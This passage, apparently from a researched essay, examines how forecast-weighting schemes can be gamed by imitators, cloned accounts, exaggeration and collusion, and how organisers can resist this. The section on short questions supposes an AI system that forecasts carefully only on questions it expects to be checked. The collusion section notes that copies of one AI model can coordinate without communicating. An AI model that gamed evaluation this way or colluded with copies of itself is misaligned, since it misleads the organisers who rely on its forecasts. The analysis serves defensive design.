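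Contribution weights can fail the stretch test, because the first part of the formula grows in proportion to p − c, the gap between the forecast and the consensus. With 20 forecasters, a consensus of 60% and a right probability of 80%, an honest forecast of 80% contributes 0.0039 and an exaggerated forecast of 100% contributes 0.0076. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the consensus is too high or too low gains nothing on average by exaggerating, unless the consensus is too close to 50%. Average forecasts usually are too close to 50%, so a forecaster could earn weight just by reporting a more extreme version of the consensus. An organiser can remove that gain by extremizing the average before measuring contributions, and can discourage informed exaggeration by also requiring a good Brier score.

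The number of questions needed to identify good forecasters depends on how much forecasters differ. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) reports that 64 matches were too few for weighting schemes, including contribution weights, to identify them easily. Chen and colleagues needed only 25 practice questions in the Good Judgment Project to choose 20 top contributors, whose weighted forecast scored 0.047 on 36 further questions. Football forecasters may have had less private information to set them apart.

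### Testing for information beyond the price

Regression offers a more direct test of whether a forecaster knows something the consensus does not. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) fits

log odds of the event = b₀ + b₁ × (log odds of the price) + b₂ × (log odds of the forecast)

and measures how much better this predicts outcomes than the same equation without the forecast. The gain is the average improvement in the logarithmic score, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

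In principle, this gain passes all three tests. A copy of the price adds nothing to an equation that already contains the price. Extremizing multiplies every log odds by a constant, so the fitted b₂ shrinks by the same factor and the gain stays the same. Random jitter tends to weaken the fit. The organiser must require a positive b₂, because otherwise a reliably wrong forecaster would get as large a gain as a reliably right one.

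Noise makes b₂ and the gain unreliable for ranking forecasters. Vaticinus Research repeatedly split ForecastBench's questions into halves and ranked AI forecasters on each half. Rankings by Brier score correlated at 0.87 between halves, rankings by b₂ at 0.22, and rankings by the gain at 0.09. Even a useless forecast raises the measured gain by 1 / (2N) on average, where N is the number of questions, or 0.018 nats with 28 questions and 0.002 with 250.

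Averages over groups are more informative. After correcting for that bias, the AI models that ForecastBench ran between July 2024 and May 2026 gained about 0.001 nats over the market price, compared with 0.091 for 23 superforecasters in the one round with published human forecasts. An organiser would need roughly 1,600 questions to have an even chance of detecting a gain as small as the models', and 21 for one the size of the superforecasters'. On the 56 market questions that both groups answered, the superforecasters gained 0.087 nats more than the models, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the human figure is imprecise. Systems from outside developers averaged a gain of 0.004, but almost all of that came from a single round. Vaticinus Research builds forecasting systems of its own.

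An organiser could estimate the gain for a whole group, such as every system built on one model, and divide the group's weight equally among its members. Subtracting the price's Brier score from each forecaster's does not work, because everyone who answered the same questions has the same amount subtracted. Their ranking doesn't change, so the best copier can still come first.

### Sealed forecasts and a separate group

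When no outcomes are available, an organiser can at least make copying harder with a version of reciprocal scoring. Forecasters submit sealed answers, and the organiser randomly divides the forecasters into two groups and scores each forecaster against the median of the other group.

The evidence on rewarding people for closeness to a peer consensus is limited. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment on unlikely events in which this reward improved accuracy about as much as rewarding a good Brier score. In an older study of Australian box-office revenues, people rewarded for closeness to the median predicted much less accurately than they did on questions scored against the real figures, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

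Sealing the answers does not hide a public market price, which both groups can look up, or make two groups of AI systems independent if they learned from the same text. It would be better to judge AI forecasters against people who have not consulted AI, and people against AI forecasters, but recruiting a second crowd is expensive. The stretch test also remains a problem, since a timid forecaster can still move closer to a bolder median by exaggerating.

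### One system with many accounts

A developer can multiply a system's influence by entering it 20 times. Combining the copies is like averaging one person's repeated estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes that averaging one person's estimates helps less than averaging different people's. A robust weighting scheme should make the copies share one weight.

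A simple way to do this is

weight of i ∝ 1 / Σ s(i, j)

where s is the similarity between forecasters i and j, from 0 for unrelated forecasters to 1 for identical ones, and the sum includes i itself. Five identical copies and one independent forecaster would then split the weight equally between the system and the person. With equal weights, the copies would have five sixths of it.

Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, sets out formal requirements for these weighting methods, including that near-duplicates share weight and that small changes in position change weights only slightly. The second requirement matters because people can evade a rule that removes accounts above a similarity threshold by altering their accounts just enough to fall below it. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) uses this argument to support discounting redundant accounts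 gradually, which also spares a platform from labeling any account as fake.

Near-duplicates appear even when nobody is cheating. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found a cluster of 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86 among up to 58 models that forecast infectious disease. By the earlier formula for correlated forecasters, those 14 are worth about 1.15 independent ones. The combined forecast improved on a simple baseline by 34%, but even much weaker models could have improved on it by a little over 80% if their errors had been unbiased and independent. The paper's own figure for that case is 97%, which is too high because the absolute error of an average falls with the square root of the number of models, not with the number itself.

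Similarity discounts can penalize forecasters for agreeing on the right answer. If an event is almost impossible, every competent forecaster will say 1% or 2%. Subtracting the consensus before measuring similarity, and measuring it mainly on questions where forecasters disagree, reduces this problem.

A developer can also disguise copies of a system by adding noise to their forecasts. Suppose the system's misjudgements have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each account adds its own random error of the same size. The correlation between the accounts' misjudgements falls from 1 to 0.5, but the added errors mostly cancel when the organiser averages the accounts, leaving a result close to the system's original forecast. However, the noise worsens each account's expected Brier score by 0.04, which a track record would reveal within a modest number of questions. Similarity discounts and track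 records therefore work better together than either does alone. Where developers have to identify themselves, an organiser can give each developer one share of the weight without having to detect copies.

### Cleaning the forecasts before measuring cues

An organiser who wants to keep using cues can first remove the easiest ways to fake them. The crowd average still uses the original forecasts, so this step doesn't reduce its accuracy.

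Rounding forecasts before counting revisions reduces the effect of jitter. If a program makes 20 one-point revisions to move from 60% to 80%, rounding to the nearest 5% turns them into four revisions. Dev, who earlier gained weight by alternating between 50% and 51%, would appear not to have updated. But Dev could get around this by alternating between 52% and 53%, which round to 50% and 55%. It is safer to count a revision only when the forecast has moved at least five points from the last counted forecast.

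Recalibration corrects for stretching. The organiser uses a person's resolved questions to find the constant that best matches their forecasts to the outcomes, then applies it to all of their forecasts. If someone has extremized everything with a constant of 2, the fitted constant will be about 0.5, which turns an 84.5% back into 70%. The organiser measures extremity only after this correction.

Fitting a constant to each forecaster requires outcomes, and when there are few, the constant should stay close to the one for the whole crowd. Giving everyone's forecasts the same spread would avoid the need for outcomes, but it would also erase the real difference between well-informed forecasters and the rest. A single constant also works poorly for a forecaster who exaggerates only on certain questions, such as those that will not resolve for decades.

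### Aggregation designed for the worst case

Aggregation methods described as "robust" guard against different threats, which may not include imitation. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) assumes that forecasters report honestly while an adversary chooses what evidence they have and how it overlaps. Its guarantees therefore protect an organiser who does not know how forecasters' information is related, but not one who faces imitators.

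*Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) allows for dishonest experts. For absolute error, it proves that the best rule in its main setting is a truncated mean, which discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging. It finds that even the best rule is vulnerable in more general settings, and it leaves probability forecasts to future work.

Truncation works against people who submit extreme false forecasts. If eight people say 70% and two saboteurs say 0%, the simple average is 56%, but dropping the two highest and two lowest forecasts raises it to 70%. Truncation favors imitators who copy the consensus, because their forecasts fall in the middle. If eight copiers say 60% and two informed people say 80%, the simple average is 64%, and dropping the two highest and two lowest forecasts removes both informed ones and lowers the average to 60%.

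*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies an organiser who learns from outcomes day by day. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but only if each day's set of forecasts comes from the same fixed distribution. The paper shows that, without this condition, no algorithm can offer the guarantee in every case. Forecasters would violate the condition if they changed their behaviour after seeing what earns weight.

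### Short questions in place of distant ones

Organisers whose questions take decades to resolve have no outcomes to work with, but they can still test people on something quicker. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour, and the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Tasks on sensitivity to base rates and on Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. But an organiser who admitted only the top quarter of scorers would have turned away one in three superforecasters.

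The test works for people but may not work for AI systems. People who reason well about base rates in a puzzle probably also do so when they forecast. But a developer could raise a model's test score by training it on thousands of similar puzzles, without improving its forecasts. An organiser would need fresh questions and would have to check, across many models, that test scores predict accuracy on real events.

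The choice of test questions can also distort the results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models about events in simulated worlds, where researchers can compare forecasts with an event's probability and not just with one outcome. It warns about selecting questions so that their probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If events in these worlds happen 20% of the time on average and nothing distinguishes one world from another, the best forecast is 20%. On the selected questions, that forecast has an average squared error of 1/12 + 0.3² ≈ 0.17, compared with 0.08 for an uninformed forecast of 50%.

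Simulated worlds have no market prices to copy, and questions about their distant future can be resolved immediately. On questions with mid-range probabilities, 24 models had an average squared error of about 0.14, whether or not the researchers reweighted the questions to allow for selection. Always answering 50% did better, with an error between 0.08 and 0.10. AI systems do much better in real tournaments, which suggests that good results where news is plentiful may not carry over to unfamiliar settings. The comparison is loose because the best tournament bots are elaborate systems that use search.

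Even for human forecasters, short-term accuracy is an uncertain guide to long-term accuracy. *Long range subjective probability* (2023) argues that predictability usually declines with time, but at different rates for different subjects. A forecaster's accuracy on next month's inflation may therefore be a better guide to their ten-year forecasts about borders, which change slowly, than to those about technology, or the reverse.

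The danger is greater if a system forecasts carefully only on questions that someone will check. Suppose its record on short-term questions gives it 40% of the weight in the crowd forecast, and it is then 30 percentage points off on a question about 2060. If everyone else is right, it pulls the crowd forecast off by 12 points and adds 0.014 to the crowd's expected Brier score. With 10% of the weight, it would pull the forecast off by three points and add 0.001. An organiser can limit the damage by capping any one system's weight on questions that nobody will score soon.

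Organisers can also make it harder to tell which questions will count. Lehmann points out that a proper score still rewards honesty when the organiser checks only some answers, as long as each has some chance of being checked. For example, people could forecast whether ten studies will replicate before the organiser picks one to repeat. But the incentive to be honest shrinks as that chance falls, so a small bonus for showing a cue could outweigh it.

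For catastrophes, waiting for the outcome can worsen forecasters' incentives. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy but gets paid only if the firm survives. The adviser does best by reporting zero risk, whatever the true risk. A forecaster of human extinction would have the same incentive.

### Collusion

Every method that scores people against their peers is vulnerable to groups that coordinate their answers. Suppose a fraction f of forecasters agree to say a on a question where everyone else says θ. If the consensus is the average, each colluder's proxy score is (1 − f)²(a − θ)² and each honest forecaster's is f²(a − θ)². Once colluders make up more than half the crowd, they look more skilled than the honest forecasters, whatever number they chose.

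Splitting forecasters into groups helps only if all the colluders are in the same group. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey, concludes that partitioning cannot stop collusion across groups, that colluders can manipulate most existing peer mechanisms, and that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) explains why payments alone cannot solve the problem. If everyone can collude and colluders can pay one another, they can compensate any member who would do better by leaving. The paper also considers one person who controls several online identities and can give each a different script, making the coordination harder to spot.

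Theoretical guarantees of honesty usually concern one participant acting alone. The equilibrium that Qiu and colleagues prove for language models, for example, does not rule out gains for a group that changes strategy together. Some older mechanisms are weaker still. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites one in which some dishonest equilibria pay more than telling the truth. It also cites a laboratory experiment in which people were truthful more often with fixed payments than with peer-based ones.

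Copies of one AI model can coordinate without communicating, since they will tend to give the same answers. A majority of forecasters can shift every standard in this section except outcomes, so an organiser who relies on peer scores has good reason to include some questions that will resolve. But colluders who can recognise those questions can answer them honestly and coordinate on the rest.

### An experiment with simulated imitators

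Researchers could compare these methods on existing records, such as the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on several hundred resolved questions:

1. Fit each method's weights on the earlier questions and measure the crowd's Brier score on the later ones.
2. Copy the records of forecasters from the less accurate half, then alter the copies to show one cue: jittered numbers, stretched forecasts, copied consensus or frequent small updates.
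3. Add these imitators until they make up 10%, 25% and 50% of the crowd.
4. Measure the crowd's score again, once with the original weighting rule and once after refitting it to data that include the imitators.
5. Repeat the test with unaltered copies of the same weak forecasters.

The last step separates the harm done by a cue from the harm done by adding weak forecasters. For the copiers, researchers should also compare the result with the original crowd's, because copying can make a weak forecaster less harmful. The refitted version would show whether an organiser who notices the imitators can recover the loss. The model of how much weight a cue deserves suggests that the organiser would recover only part of it.

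The arithmetic above gives predictions to check. Each entry is the effect on an imitator's own weight.

| Method | Jitter | Stretching | Copying the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Slight fall | Rise if the consensus is bolder | Rise |
| Track record | Slight fall | Fall if calibrated | Rise for weak forecasters |
| Contribution | Slight fall | Rise if the forecaster knows which way the crowd errs | Zero weight |
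| Regression gain | Fall | No change | No gain, but very noisy |

A test with a few hundred questions would detect only fairly large losses in accuracy. If imitators move the crowd's forecast by five points on each of 190 questions, the average difference in Brier scores has a standard error of up to 0.0036 due to luck, so a loss would have to exceed about 0.007 to be distinguishable from luck. Researchers could reduce the effect of luck by simulating outcomes, as the World Cup study did when it treated one participant's forecasts as the true probabilities and simulated the tournament 100,000 times. The results would then depend on whose forecasts they treated as true.

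In the closest published test, *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) added hypothetical saboteurs to tournament data and report that contribution weights still performed strongly. Their slides describe 50 simulation runs with team data. Without saboteurs, the Brier scores for these data were 0.048 for untrained teams and 0.028 for trained ones. Saboteurs are an easy case for this method because anyone who consistently makes the crowd worse gets no weight. An imitator who exaggerates the consensus would be a harder test.

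Budescu and Chen also tested contribution weights on simulated forecasters who had no lasting expertise, but whose answers had the same average and spread as the real crowd's on every event. The weights still scored better than always saying 50%, but worse than they did with real people. Part of the method's success therefore comes from finding people who are repeatedly better than the crowd.

*SPOCC* (2019) reports an experiment in which adding copies of one classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) severely reduced the accuracy of weighted voting, even in a version that gave much more weight to the better classifiers. Exact copies did not affect a method that learned how the classifiers' answers fit together. According to the paper, however, that method would probably go wrong if the copies differed slightly, and an imitator could arrange this by making small changes to the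 forecasts it copies.
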